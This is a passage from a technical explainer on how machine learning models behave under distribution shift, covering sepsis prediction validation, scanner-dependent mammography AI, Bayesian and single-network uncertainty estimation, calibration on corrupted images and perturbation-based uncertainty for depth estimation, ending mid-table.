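The overall error rate is 13.5%. Without restrictions, the worst half is all 50 older patients, with an error rate of 21%. This describes a hospital that treats only older people. If the age distribution must stay the same, the worst half is the 25 younger and 25 older patients who had the test, with an error rate of 20%. This describes a hospital that has the same mix of ages and tests everyone.

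In general, let s be the group's share of the data and e the expected error for a patient with given values of the shifting and fixed variables. Let h, between 0 and 1, be the probability of including that patient. The method maximises

E[h × e] / s, subject to E[h | fixed variables] = s.

The solution ranks patients by e within each combination of the fixed variables and takes the worst share s. With many variables, a second machine learning model has to estimate e. Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore estimate each patient's e from other patients' data and correct for errors in the estimates, which also lets them calculate confidence intervals.

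Repeating this for many group sizes gives a curve of worst-case performance. In a group containing a fraction s of the data, any type of patient can be at most 1/s times as common as in the full data. A group with half the data, for instance, can represent a hospital that orders a test up to twice as often. A hospital that knows its ordering rate can find the matching group size on the curve and see how badly the model might perform on its patients.

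Subbaswamy and colleagues tried this on a model for diagnosing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in emergency patients. They let test ordering shift while holding demographics and disease status fixed. The original hospital ordered the test for 11% of patients, and a second hospital with similar patients ordered it for 23%. On the curve, the worst group with a 23% ordering rate contained 39% of the patients. The model's accuracy at the second hospital was lower than at the first and close to the estimate for this group. This result is encouraging, but it is only one check. High accuracy is also easy to achieve here, because only 2.1% of patients had sepsis, so a model that never diagnosed it would be 97.9% accurate.

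The smaller the worst groups were, the weaker the link between having the test and having sepsis. The model should therefore do worse at hospitals that test widely instead of selectively, though doubling the ordering rate reduced its accuracy only slightly.

The method can only change how common different cases are in the existing data. Emergency department records can't show what happens in intensive care, and if every blood sample went through the same machine, selecting different patients can't show the effect of using another one. Estimates for very small groups also need a lot of data and can be too optimistic.

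### The Epic Sepsis Model

A drop in performance is harder to explain once a model is in use. The Epic Sepsis Model, made by the health software company Epic Systems, scores hospital patients from 0 to 100 using their electronic records. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their medical centre between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, or 7%.

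The c-statistic was 0.63, compared with the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At the alert threshold of 6, the model raised alerts in 18% of hospitalisations but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only about 12% of the patients with alerts had sepsis. The model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

The study measured a gap in performance but did not isolate measurement differences as its cause. The researchers attributed the gap mainly to how Epic had defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when clinicians intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria closer to those of US health agencies.

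In later work at Michigan, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) found that the model's c-statistic within a single hospital depended on when its scores were made. It was 0.87 when they counted every score up to discharge, 0.62 when they counted only scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.47 when they also excluded scores from after the first sign of treatment. Antibiotics were among the model's inputs, so some of its apparent accuracy came from doctors who already suspected sepsis.

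In 2022, Epic released a second version that hospitals can train on their own data. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, including Michigan. The c-statistic ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. Even so, at a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of patients with alerts had sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital can't safely copy another's setting. Because all four systems had tuned the model locally, the results don't show how it performs without tuning.

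The new version also depends on how quickly a hospital runs its tests. Its scores in the first hour are unreliable without a blood count, so Epic recommends ignoring them. Wong and colleagues therefore had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the old one.

The definition of sepsis still affects the results. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The c-statistic for the same patients was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions the researchers used.

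### New scanners and new software

Medical images give clearer evidence about the effect of measurement differences, because researchers can compare equipment across similar patients. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) studied three AI systems that score breast X-rays for signs of cancer. They set each system's threshold on images from one manufacturer's machines and applied it to images from another's. With thresholds set on Philips images, the systems detected 13% to 33% fewer cancers on GE images. With the manufacturers swapped, they detected 11% to 33% more cancers, but false positives rose by 63% to 442%. Age, breast density and the share of women with cancer were similar across the screening sites, so the equipment is the more likely cause.

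In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem for one commercial system on three devices in Switzerland. Their data included only 130 cancers in total, so the figures for each device are rough.

Software updates can have the same effect as new machines. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026) describes a British screening programme where using the manufacturer's threshold would have meant recalling 48.3% of women for further tests. Local calibration reduced this to 13.0%, but the rate roughly tripled after a software upgrade on the X-ray equipment. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that Google's mammography system also needed a new threshold when researchers ran it live at 12 British sites. The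 direction of the effect is hard to predict. In *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* (2025), two models for diagnosing breast cancer from ultrasound did better on images from the updated software, and a third did worse.

Recent professional guidance calls for more checking when the change is larger. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (2026) treats a new model of slide scanner as a major change that requires a comprehensive new validation. For a replacement scanner of the same model, a laboratory can compare the colours in scans of a reference slide and check that the AI's outputs stay within set limits. The guide also recommends processing some slides on both the old and new systems where possible. Because both systems measure the same tissue, any difference in the AI's output must come from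 the equipment.

### Editing a heartbeat to test a prediction

A doctor can't run a validation study on one patient but may be able to test the prediction for that patient. *Intuitively Assessing ML Model Reliability through Example-Based Explanations and Editing Model Inputs* (2021) describes a tool for testing individual predictions from a neural network that classifies single heartbeats as normal or as one of three abnormal types. The network was right on 98.3% of heartbeats overall but only about 70% of the two rarest types.

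The tool lets doctors amplify, dampen, stretch or compress all or part of a recording and see how the output changes. In one example, the network gave a narrow beat a label that narrowness helps to indicate. Stretching the beat should make it look more normal, and the output did move towards "normal", which was evidence that the network was working properly. A large change after a tiny edit would be a reason for doubt. The tool also displays the 50 training examples, and their labels, that the network represents most similarly to the patient's beat.

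Eleven physicians and three medical students tried three versions of the tool. The baseline version highlighted the parts of the recording that mattered most to the prediction. The second showed the similar examples, and the third added the editor. Each version came with 12 heartbeats, four of which the network had labeled incorrectly. The participants agreed with its predictions at these rates:

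| Prediction | Highlighting | Similar examples | Similar examples and editor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 64% | 70% | 67% |
| Incorrect | 73% | 48% | 50% |

With highlighting, people often found reasons to accept wrong predictions. The similar examples made them more cautious, but the editor brought no further improvement. With 14 people and four incorrect predictions per version, the study could easily have missed a small benefit. Participants did use the editor to check whether the network's responses made medical sense. The similar examples instead helped them see when the network might have had little relevant data to learn from, because even the closest ones looked unlike the patient's heartbeat.

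## Bayesian models: how uncertainty depends on distance from the training data

A Bayesian model's uncertainty can show when the model lacks relevant training data. The physicians in the heartbeat study had to judge this from similar examples. A Bayesian model starts with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible values of its parameters. The training data turn the prior into a narrower distribution, the posterior. To make a prediction, the model averages the predictions from all parameter values, weighted by their posterior probability. Its uncertainty is high where plausible parameter values give different predictions.

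People generally expect this uncertainty to be low for inputs that resemble the training data and high for inputs that don't. In *Information-theoretic Analysis of Test Data Sensitivity in Uncertainty*, Futami and Iwata (2023) try to formalize this expectation mathematically. They define test data sensitivity as the information that one training point carries about a test point, given all the other training points. Despite its name, it does not measure how much the output changes when the input changes.

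### Splitting the entropy

Entropy describes the spread of a prediction with a single number. It is the average of −ln p(y) over the possible outcomes y, where p(y) is the predicted probability or probability density. For a Gaussian with variance v, it equals ½ ln(2πev), so a larger variance means a higher entropy. The unit is the nat when natural logarithms are used, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

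Suppose y = wx + noise, so the line passes through the origin and only its slope w is unknown. The noise has variance 1, and the prior for w is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The precision of w (one divided by its variance) starts at 1, and each training point at x = 1 adds 1 to it. After two such points the precision is 3, so the variance of w is 1/3. The variance of a prediction at a new input x is therefore 1 + x²/3, which is 1.33 at x = 1 and 6.33 at x = 4.

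Xu and Raginsky (2020), in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning*, give a general way to split such uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. They compare the lowest average loss that anyone could achieve by learning from the data with the lowest average loss for someone who knew the true parameters W. The second loss is the aleatoric part, and the difference between the two is the epistemic part. If the loss is −ln of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, the split becomes

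H(Y | X, D) = H(Y | X, W) + I(W; Y | X, D),

where D is the training data, H is entropy, and I is mutual information, the average amount by which learning W would reduce the uncertainty about Y. In the regression example, the aleatoric part is 1.42 nats at every x. The epistemic part is ½ ln(1 + x²/3), or 0.14 nats at x = 1 and 0.92 at x = 4. The ensemble calculation for the eye scans estimates the same kind of quantity from a few trained models.

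Xu and Raginsky prove that the epistemic part never grows as data accumulate, and that for smooth models with d parameters and n training points it shrinks at least as fast as d/(2n). With 100 training points at x = 1, the epistemic part at x = 1 is 0.0049 nats, and d/(2n) is 0.005. They also prove that the epistemic part is at most I(W; D)/n, where I(W; D) is the information in the whole training set about the parameters. But this limit doesn't depend on the test point, so it can't explain why uncertainty is higher for some inputs than for others.

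### What one training point contributes

Futami and Iwata replace the limit with an exact formula. Let Z be the test point, with its input and outcome, and let Z₁ to Z_N be the training points. The sensitivity between the test point and training point n is

I(Z; Zₙ | the other training points) = H(Z | the other training points) − H(Z | D).

This is how much the entropy at the test point falls when Zₙ joins the rest of the data. Their theorem then states that

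epistemic uncertainty = A − B − C,

where

- A = I(W; D)/N is the information in the training set about the parameters, per training point.
- B is the average of the sensitivities between the test point and each of the N training points.
- C = (1/N) Σ n × I(Zₙ₊₁; Zₙ | Z₁, …, Zₙ₋₁), summed from n = 1 to N − 1, measures how much the training points repeat one another.

The regression example shows why B and C have minus signs. If every input is 1, the first training point provides 0.347 nats of information about the slope, and the second provides only 0.203 because it partly repeats the first. The outcome of the third point, which is the test point, would provide 0.144 nats. This is the epistemic uncertainty. A is the average of the first two values, 0.275. Subtracting B (0.059) and C (0.072) from A leaves 0.144.

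Futami and Iwata interpret B to mean that uncertainty at a test point falls when a training point carries more information about it. This is true of any one test point, but when different test points are compared, uncertainty can be higher where the training points are more informative. Removing one of the two training points raises the predictive variance from 1.33 to 1.5 at x = 1, and from 6.33 to 9 at x = 4. The sensitivity is half the logarithm of the ratio of the new variance to the old, so it is 0.059 nats at x = 1 and 0.176 at x = 4. The training point is about three times as informative at x = 4, where uncertainty is also much greater. A small error in the slope moves the line further at x = 4 than at x = 1, so a better estimate of the slope helps more there.

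### Inner product or distance

In this model, removing a training point at xₙ raises the variance at x by

(x S xₙ)² / (1 − S xₙ²),

where S is the variance of the slope given all the data. With S = 1/3 and xₙ = 1, the increase is 0.17 at x = 1 and 2.67 at x = 4. If the model uses several features of each input, x S xₙ becomes φ(x)ᵀSφ(xₙ), where φ is the list of features and S is the covariance matrix of their coefficients. This is an inner product, the sum of products that also appears in the definition of a weighted sum. Futami and Iwata prove upper and lower bounds on the sensitivity that both contain its square, and they describe S as a metric for the similarity between training and test data.

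Similarity in this sense differs from closeness because the inner product grows with the size of x, and squaring it removes the sign. The inputs 4 and −4 are at distances of 3 and 5 from the training data, but they have the same variance and the same sensitivity. At x = 0, which is closer to the data than either, the sensitivity is zero because the line passes through the origin whatever its slope.

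A Gaussian process is a Bayesian model that places a prior on whole functions instead of slopes. Its kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. With the squared-exponential kernel exp(−(x − x′)²/2), the correlation depends only on the distance between the inputs and falls quickly as that distance grows. The table compares both models after two training points at x = 1. Both models have a noise variance of 1, and the Gaussian process has a prior variance of 1 for the function's value at every input.

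| Test input | Linear model: variance with two points, with one | Linear model: sensitivity | Gaussian process: variance with two points, with one | Gaussian process: sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0 | 1.75, 1.82 | 0.017 |
| 1 | 1.33, 1.50 | 0.059 | 1.33, 1.50 | 0.059 |
| 4 | 6.33, 9.00 | 0.176 | 2.00, 2.00 | 0.000005 |

The two models agree exactly at x = 1. At x = 4, the training points have almost no effect on the Gaussian process's prediction, so its variance returns to 2, the prior variance plus the noise. This matches the usual expectation that uncertainty is high where the data are uninformative. Which model is more appropriate depends on the true relationship. If it is a line through the origin, measurements at x = 1 do help with prediction at x = 4, and the Gaussian process makes almost no use of them. If the relationship bends after x = 1, the linear model's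 variance at x = 4 has no sound basis.

The kernel also determines which inputs count as distant. The kernel above has a length scale of 1. With a length scale of 10, the variance at x = 4 would be only 1.39.

### What the theorem does not cover

Futami and Iwata assume that the model family contains the true relationship and that test inputs come from the same distribution as training inputs. In the regression example, a test input of 4 violates the second assumption if all training inputs are 1. Using the sensitivity at x = 4 in the formula gives 0.275 − 0.176 − 0.072 = 0.027 nats, but the actual epistemic uncertainty there is 0.92. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for unfamiliar inputs, where people most want uncertainty to rise.

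The quantities in the theorem are also averages over test inputs, so they don't describe an individual prediction. *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) splits the expected loss at a single input into the lowest loss possible there and the excess over it. Calculating this split exactly still requires knowing the true distribution of outcomes. *Excess risk analysis for epistemic uncertainty with application to variational inference* (2022) calls the assumptions behind Xu and Raginsky's analysis "clearly impractical", because they include a correct model and an exact posterior, which are rare for large networks.

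Futami and Iwata prove that the sensitivity term shrinks faster than 1/N, so it soon becomes negligible. With 100 training points at x = 1, A is 0.0231 nats, C is 0.0181 and B is 0.00005. The theorem precisely defines the link between test and training points, but with this much data the link accounts for very little of the average uncertainty.

### Feature collapse

Ordinary neural networks lack even the Gaussian process's built-in measure of distance. A deep classifier consists of a feature extractor, which turns the input into a list of numbers, and an output layer, which turns those numbers into class probabilities. Confidence depends mostly on how far the features are from the decision boundary. For example, the classifier sigmoid(4x − 2) returns a probability above 0.99999 at x = 4, even if all its training inputs were between 0 and 1.

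Replacing the output layer with a Gaussian process helps uncertainty grow with distance from the training data but doesn't guarantee it, because the process receives features instead of the original input. If the extractor gives an unfamiliar photograph the same features as a familiar one, the output layer's predictions for both will be equally confident. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) call this feature collapse in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*.

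One example has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that both have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in the training data. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from occasional errors. The most accurate classifier ignores x₂, so it treats the point (1, 1000) exactly like (1, 0). This is a fault if x₂ is a medical measurement, because a value of 1,000 should be flagged, but it is correct if x₂ is the surface temperature of a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so they don't show which changes in the inputs should matter.

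The training objective can make feature collapse worse. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2021) analyses networks that learn features and a Gaussian process together. Part of the objective penalises the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of similarities between training points. For two points with similarity k and a noise variance of 0.1, this determinant is 1.21 − k². It falls from 1.21 to 0.21 as k rises from 0 to 1, so the network can reduce the penalty by moving the two points' features closer together.

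The effect can be severe. The 2021 study trained networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether their uncertainty could distinguish CIFAR-10 images from those in SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers. Methods were scored by AUROC, which is calculated in the same way as the c-statistic and here is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. One existing method scored 0.498, no better than guessing, although it classified 93.6% of the CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a constraint against feature collapse, it scored 0.959, and a second method improved from 0.876 to 0.958. The constrained networks also had a different architecture, which may explain part of the improvement.

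### Limiting sensitivity from both sides

The constraint is a two-sided Lipschitz condition. If h is the feature extractor, then for any two inputs x and x′,

L₁ × distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ L₂ × distance(x, x′),

where L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The upper limit is the ordinary Lipschitz constant. The lower limit prevents feature collapse, because different inputs must have different features.

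In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) build this condition into a method called SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process). It uses residual layers, each of which adds a learned correction g(x) to its input x. If g has a Lipschitz constant of α, the corrections for two inputs differ by at most α times the distance between the inputs. The layer therefore multiplies that distance by at least 1 − α and at most 1 + α. Over m layers, the limits are (1 − α)ᵐ and (1 + α)ᵐ.

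SNGP controls α through spectral normalization, which estimates the most each weight matrix can stretch a vector and scales the matrix down if this exceeds a chosen limit. SNGP's output layer is an approximate Gaussian process, so uncertainty increases with distance from the training data in the feature space.

The guarantee still allows large distortions. With α = 0.5 and ten layers, the distance between two inputs' features can be anywhere from a thousandth of the original distance to 58 times it. According to the 2021 study, SNGP also does not constrain batch normalization, a step that rescales values between layers and can stretch distances up to about 12 times in trained networks. Nor can the condition hold for every possible image. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers, and no continuous function can reduce them to 640 features and keep all images distinct. At best, the condition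 can hold for a smaller set, such as realistic photographs.

SNGP approximates a Gaussian process with a finite number of random features, so its output layer is a Bayesian linear model, like the one in the regression example but with features that can't grow without limit. With enough training data, the uncertainty about all its coefficients becomes very small, so its predictive uncertainty shrinks even in regions without data. In a one-dimensional test by van Amersfoort and colleagues in 2021, SNGP's uncertainty was suitably high in a gap between training points when there were 1,000 of them, but with a million it was as low in the gap as elsewhere. Their own method, DUE, uses a different approximation that avoids this problem.

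DUQ, or deterministic uncertainty quantification, is the method from the 2020 study by van Amersfoort and colleagues. It has no Gaussian process. For each class it keeps a centroid, a running average of the features of that class's training images. It predicts the class with the nearest centroid and uses the distance to that centroid as its uncertainty. To discourage feature collapse, it adds the penalty

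λ × (‖gradient‖² − 1)²

to the training loss, where the gradient describes how the sum of the class scores changes with the input. The penalty applies when the gradient is too small as well as when it is too large. However, a function can have a gradient of length 1 and still ignore changes in every other direction, so the penalty does not enforce the lower limit. The researchers themselves call their explanation of why it works "speculative".

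On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the penalty raised DUQ's AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 but lowered its classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary network had an AUROC of 0.906, and an ensemble of five had 0.933. DUQ is faster than the ensemble, which has to run every member for each prediction. Methods that perturb the input also have to run the same network several times.

*Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ did not train to a reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until spectral normalization replaced the gradient penalty. In *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) found that a simpler method did better than both DUQ and SNGP. They trained an ordinary classifier with residual layers and spectral normalization, then fitted a Gaussian to the features of each class and used the resulting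 density to measure how familiar an input was. This suggests that the constrained features matter more than the special output layers. But the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) cautions that the reliability of all these methods depends on architecture and training choices.

Distance from the training data is only one source of uncertainty. The classification of an image that falls between two classes can be uncertain even if the training set contains many similar images. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a longer paper on SNGP, therefore recommends treating distance from the decision boundary as equally important as distance from the training data.

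### Calibration on corrupted images

Recognising that house numbers are unfamiliar is easier than judging how much a blurred photograph should lower confidence. Researchers usually measure the second ability with expected calibration error. They group predictions by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighted by group size. If a network's average confidence in one group is 90% and it gets 80% of those predictions right, the gap is 10 percentage points.

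In an early large comparison, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) applied 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five intensities to CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. As the corruption increased, accuracy fell and calibration got worse, meaning that the networks' confidence did not fall as fast as their accuracy.

Temperature scaling, a standard correction, did not fix overconfidence on corrupted images. It divides all of a network's raw scores by a constant chosen on clean images. In a two-class example with a score difference of 3, dividing by 2 lowers confidence from 95% to 82%. But a constant that suits clean images can't correct overconfidence that grows with the corruption. Ensembles performed best under strong corruption, and five networks were enough for most of their advantage. Doubling the width of a single network did not help,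 so the ensembles' advantage did not come from their greater size.

Liu and colleagues then tested SNGP on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images:

| Method | Accuracy: clean, corrupted | Calibration error in points: clean, corrupted | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 96.0%, 72.9% | 2.3, 15.3 | 3.9 ms |
| DUQ | 94.7%, 71.6% | 3.4, 18.3 | 8.7 ms |
| SNGP | 95.9%, 74.6% | 1.8, 9.0 | 6.3 ms |
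| Ensemble of ten | 96.6%, 77.9% | 1.0, 8.7 | 38.1 ms |

SNGP was nearly as well calibrated as the ensemble on corrupted images, at a sixth of the running time. It needed both of its parts, since the calibration error was 17.8 points with only spectral normalization and 17.5 with only the Gaussian process layer, both worse than the ordinary network's. In the same study, DUQ was much better than the ordinary network at detecting house numbers but worse calibrated on corrupted images, so doing well at one task doesn't guarantee doing well at the other.

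Newer networks do not fit the 2019 pattern. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three older image classifiers with three newer ones, ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. The newer ones were underconfident on clean ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt, for example, was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 9.4 points. As corruption increased, the newer networks' calibration error fell while that of the older ones rose. On ImageNetV2, a replicated ImageNet test set, calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points for the newer networks and rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points for the older ones.

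This improvement is partly a coincidence. Corruption tends to raise confidence relative to accuracy, which cancels out some underconfidence. For example, if corruption lowers a network's confidence from 77% to 68% and its accuracy from 86% to 70%, the gap shrinks from 9 points to 2, even though accuracy has fallen more than confidence. Correcting the underconfidence on clean images removes this margin. For EVA, the calibration error at the highest corruption intensity was 3.4 points higher with temperature scaling than without it.

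In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including new scanners, hospitals and places, rather than artificial corruption. Models that started from a foundation model were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles improved calibration further. For single models, adding a few unrelated images (photographs of textures) to the recalibration data helped most. Better calibration on shifted data often meant worse calibration on familiar data, so the best method depends on how much shift a user expects.

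Networks also seem to lose less confidence when content is unfamiliar than when image quality is poor. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) compares corrupted images with clear images of unseen subtypes of known classes. When both caused the same loss of accuracy, average confidence fell by 17.3 points for corruption but 9.9 for new subtypes. Feature collapse is a possible explanation, since a network trained to give all members of a class similar features may give those features to a new subtype too.

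Good calibration under one type of image corruption is a poor predictor of good calibration under another. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested 16 image encoders on satellite data. Swin-Tiny was the best calibrated when clouds covered more than a small part of the image, but its calibration ranked in the middle under motion blur. The encoders' accuracy rankings on clean images and on images with sensor noise were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.05 at medium noise intensity.

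### Adding uncertainty to a finished network

SNGP and DUQ both require training a network in a particular way, but many users start with a pretrained network that they can't or don't want to change. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg and colleagues, 2026) introduces GAPA, a method for such cases. GAPA attaches Gaussian processes to a network's activation functions, the simple functions, such as ReLU, applied inside each layer.

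GAPA runs training inputs through the network and stores the values that enter the chosen activation functions. It then treats each activation function as a Gaussian process whose prior mean is the original function. The function's outputs at the stored values match this mean exactly, so fitting the process to them changes neither the mean nor the network's predictions. Only the variance changes, and it is small near the stored values and grows with distance from them. To save time, GAPA compresses the stored values into representative points and uses only the 50 nearest for each new input.

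GAPA then propagates the variance through the rest of the network to the output by linearization, as in the battery example, but leaves out the covariances between units. This makes GAPA fast, but its output variance is approximate.

With a pretrained ResNet-44 classifier, GAPA separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN with an AUROC of 0.931, compared with 0.885 for the original network and 0.901 for SNGP. With the larger ResNet-56, GAPA reached 0.953. One competing method scored slightly higher on that network, at 0.960, but took 364 seconds to run the test, compared with GAPA's 3.3. GAPA did not always improve calibration on familiar data. On handwritten digits, the calibration error rose from 0.5 points to between 1.3 and 1.6, depending on the version.

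GAPA has no constraint against feature collapse. If earlier layers have given an unfamiliar input the same values as a familiar one, GAPA gives both the same variance. Its results therefore depend on which layer it is attached to. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, a language model with about three billion parameters, later layers gave better results and some middle layers did noticeably worse.

Bergna and colleagues stored about 12 million sets of LLaMA's activation values from Wikipedia text and tested whether GAPA could distinguish other Wikipedia text from general web pages. With more than about 1,000 representative points, GAPA did better than any single rescaling of the model's raw scores could. But LLaMA's original training data probably included similar web pages. The higher uncertainty on web pages therefore reflected their distance from the stored Wikipedia text, not from everything LLaMA was trained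 on.

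## Depth-estimation networks: whether unstable outputs reveal errors

GAPA needs training inputs and access to a network's activation functions. A simpler way to estimate a trained network's uncertainty is to perturb the network, run it several times and measure how much its outputs vary. This works to the extent that the outputs that vary most are also the most likely to be wrong.

Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, tested the idea on depth estimation and super-resolution. A depth-estimation network takes a single photograph and estimates the distance from the camera to whatever each pixel shows. A super-resolution network turns a small image into a larger, sharper one. Unlike a classifier, which returns probabilities, these networks usually return one value per output with no stated uncertainty.

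### Three ways to perturb a finished network

Mi and colleagues used three kinds of perturbation:

- **Flips and rotations.** The user flips or rotates the image, runs the network and reverses the change in the output so that the pixels line up again. This requires no access to the inside of the network.
- **Noise.** The user adds small Gaussian random numbers to the values that one layer passes to the next.
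- **Dropout.** The user sets a random share of one layer's values to zero.

The uncertainty at each pixel is the variance of the outputs there, while the prediction comes from the unperturbed network. The perturbation must be mild enough to add little error. For super-resolution, Mi and colleagues used up to eight combinations of flips and quarter turns. For depth, they used only the original image and its mirror image, because depth networks rely on photographs being the right way up.

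They compared these methods with three that require special training. Monte Carlo dropout applies dropout during both training and use. An ensemble has four or eight separately trained networks. Learned variance trains a network to predict the spread of its own errors. The depth network's training code was not public, so its only baseline was Monte Carlo dropout.

Correlation between uncertainty and absolute error, per pixel and then averaged over each image:

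| Method | Depth | Super-resolution, SRGAN | Super-resolution, SRResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and rotations | 0.21, 0.60 | 0.39, 0.93 | 0.27, 0.36 |
| Noise | 0.29, 0.71 | 0.29, 0.78 | 0.22, 0.06 |
| Dropout in use only | 0.28, 0.68 | 0.38, 0.88 | 0.30, 0.40 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.13, 0.47 | 0.39, 0.94 | 0.31, 0.38 |
| Ensemble of eight | not tested | 0.33, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.05 |
| Learned variance | not tested | 0.39, 0.48 | 0.39, 0.62 |

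In depth estimation, perturbation was better at identifying which images had large errors than which pixels did. The correlation with error was 0.71 across images, which accounts for half of the variation in error, but only 0.29 across pixels, which accounts for 8%. All three perturbations outperformed Monte Carlo dropout, but the depth network's only dropout layer was near the output. Mi and colleagues expect that retraining the network with dropout in the middle layers would have closed the gap.

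For super-resolution, the best perturbations matched or beat the ensemble, but learned variance was clearly best on SRResNet. The test set has only 14 images, so the per-image figures are rough. The table shows each method with its best settings, but choosing the right layer and noise strength requires images with known errors, which the user of a finished network may not have.

### The gap in the argument from Chebyshev's inequality

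Mi and colleagues justify using variance as uncertainty with Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity can be far from its own mean. Let Z be the prediction under a random perturbation, m its mean and V its variance. For any distance t,

P(|Z − m| ≥ t) ≤ V/t².

But users care about the distance from the true value Y. Let C be the distance between m and Y, which is the bias of the average prediction. If Z is at least t from the truth, it must be at least t − C from its own mean. Therefore, for any t greater than C,

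P(|Z − Y| ≥ t) ≤ V/(t − C)².

This bound is correct, but calculating C requires the true value. Mi and colleagues therefore drop C and use V alone, which leaves out the error that all the perturbed predictions share.

Suppose a photograph shows a mirror 2 metres away, and the network returns the distance to the reflected wall. Four perturbed runs give 4.9, 5.0, 5.0 and 5.1 metres. The mean is 5.0 and the variance is 0.005, so by Chebyshev's inequality at most 2% of the runs can be half a metre or more from 5.0. Yet every run is wrong by about 3 metres. The average squared error is the variance plus the square of the mean's error, or 0.005 + 9, so the variance accounts for less than a thousandth of it. Flipping the photograph doesn't reveal the error either, because a flipped reflection still looks like a room.

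At the blurred edge of a chair that is also 2 metres away, the runs might give 1.0, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.0 metres. Their variance is 0.625, or 125 times as high, but their mean is 2 metres, the true distance.

Variance is still useful because bias and instability often occur together. In the depth photographs, variance was usually high in distant and finely detailed areas, where errors also tended to be large. To see how much the missing term matters, Mi and colleagues calculated V/(t − C)² for SRGAN using the true images. The per-pixel correlation with error rose from 0.38 to 0.59 for dropout and from 0.29 to 0.58 for noise, but only from 0.39 to 0.42 for flips and rotations. Some improvement was inevitable because C already measures error.

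### Later tests on depth networks

Hornauer, El-Ghoussani and Belagiannis (2025) compared perturbations with ensembles on photographs taken from a moving car in *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation*. They removed the most uncertain pixels first and tracked the root-mean-square error of the rest. Their score is the improvement over removing pixels at random, so a negative score means the uncertainty estimate did worse than random removal. For a network trained on video from one camera, dropout applied only at prediction time scored 2.51, and an ensemble of eight networks scored −0.75. The variance of predictions across flipped, rotated, noisy and greyscale versions of the image scored −0.21.

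The ensemble did worse here than when its networks trained on pairs of images from two cameras, which gave a score of 0.96. Training on single-camera video also requires estimating how the camera moved, which adds another source of error.

Hornauer and colleagues' own method also flips the image, but it uses gradients to measure how strongly the difference between the two depth maps depends on the values inside the network. On the video-trained network, this method scored 2.83, while simply comparing the two maps scored 0.41. But if both maps contain the same error, their squared difference and its gradients are zero, so this method would miss the mirror too.

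Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models*, tested a newer foundation model, DepthAnythingV2. They counted a pixel as wrong if its predicted and true depths differed by a factor of 1.25 or more, and as uncertain if its uncertainty was above the median for its image. Random guessing would therefore mark about half of the wrong pixels as uncertain. The smallest version of the model gave these results:

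| Photographs | Flips | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of ten output modules | Learned variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
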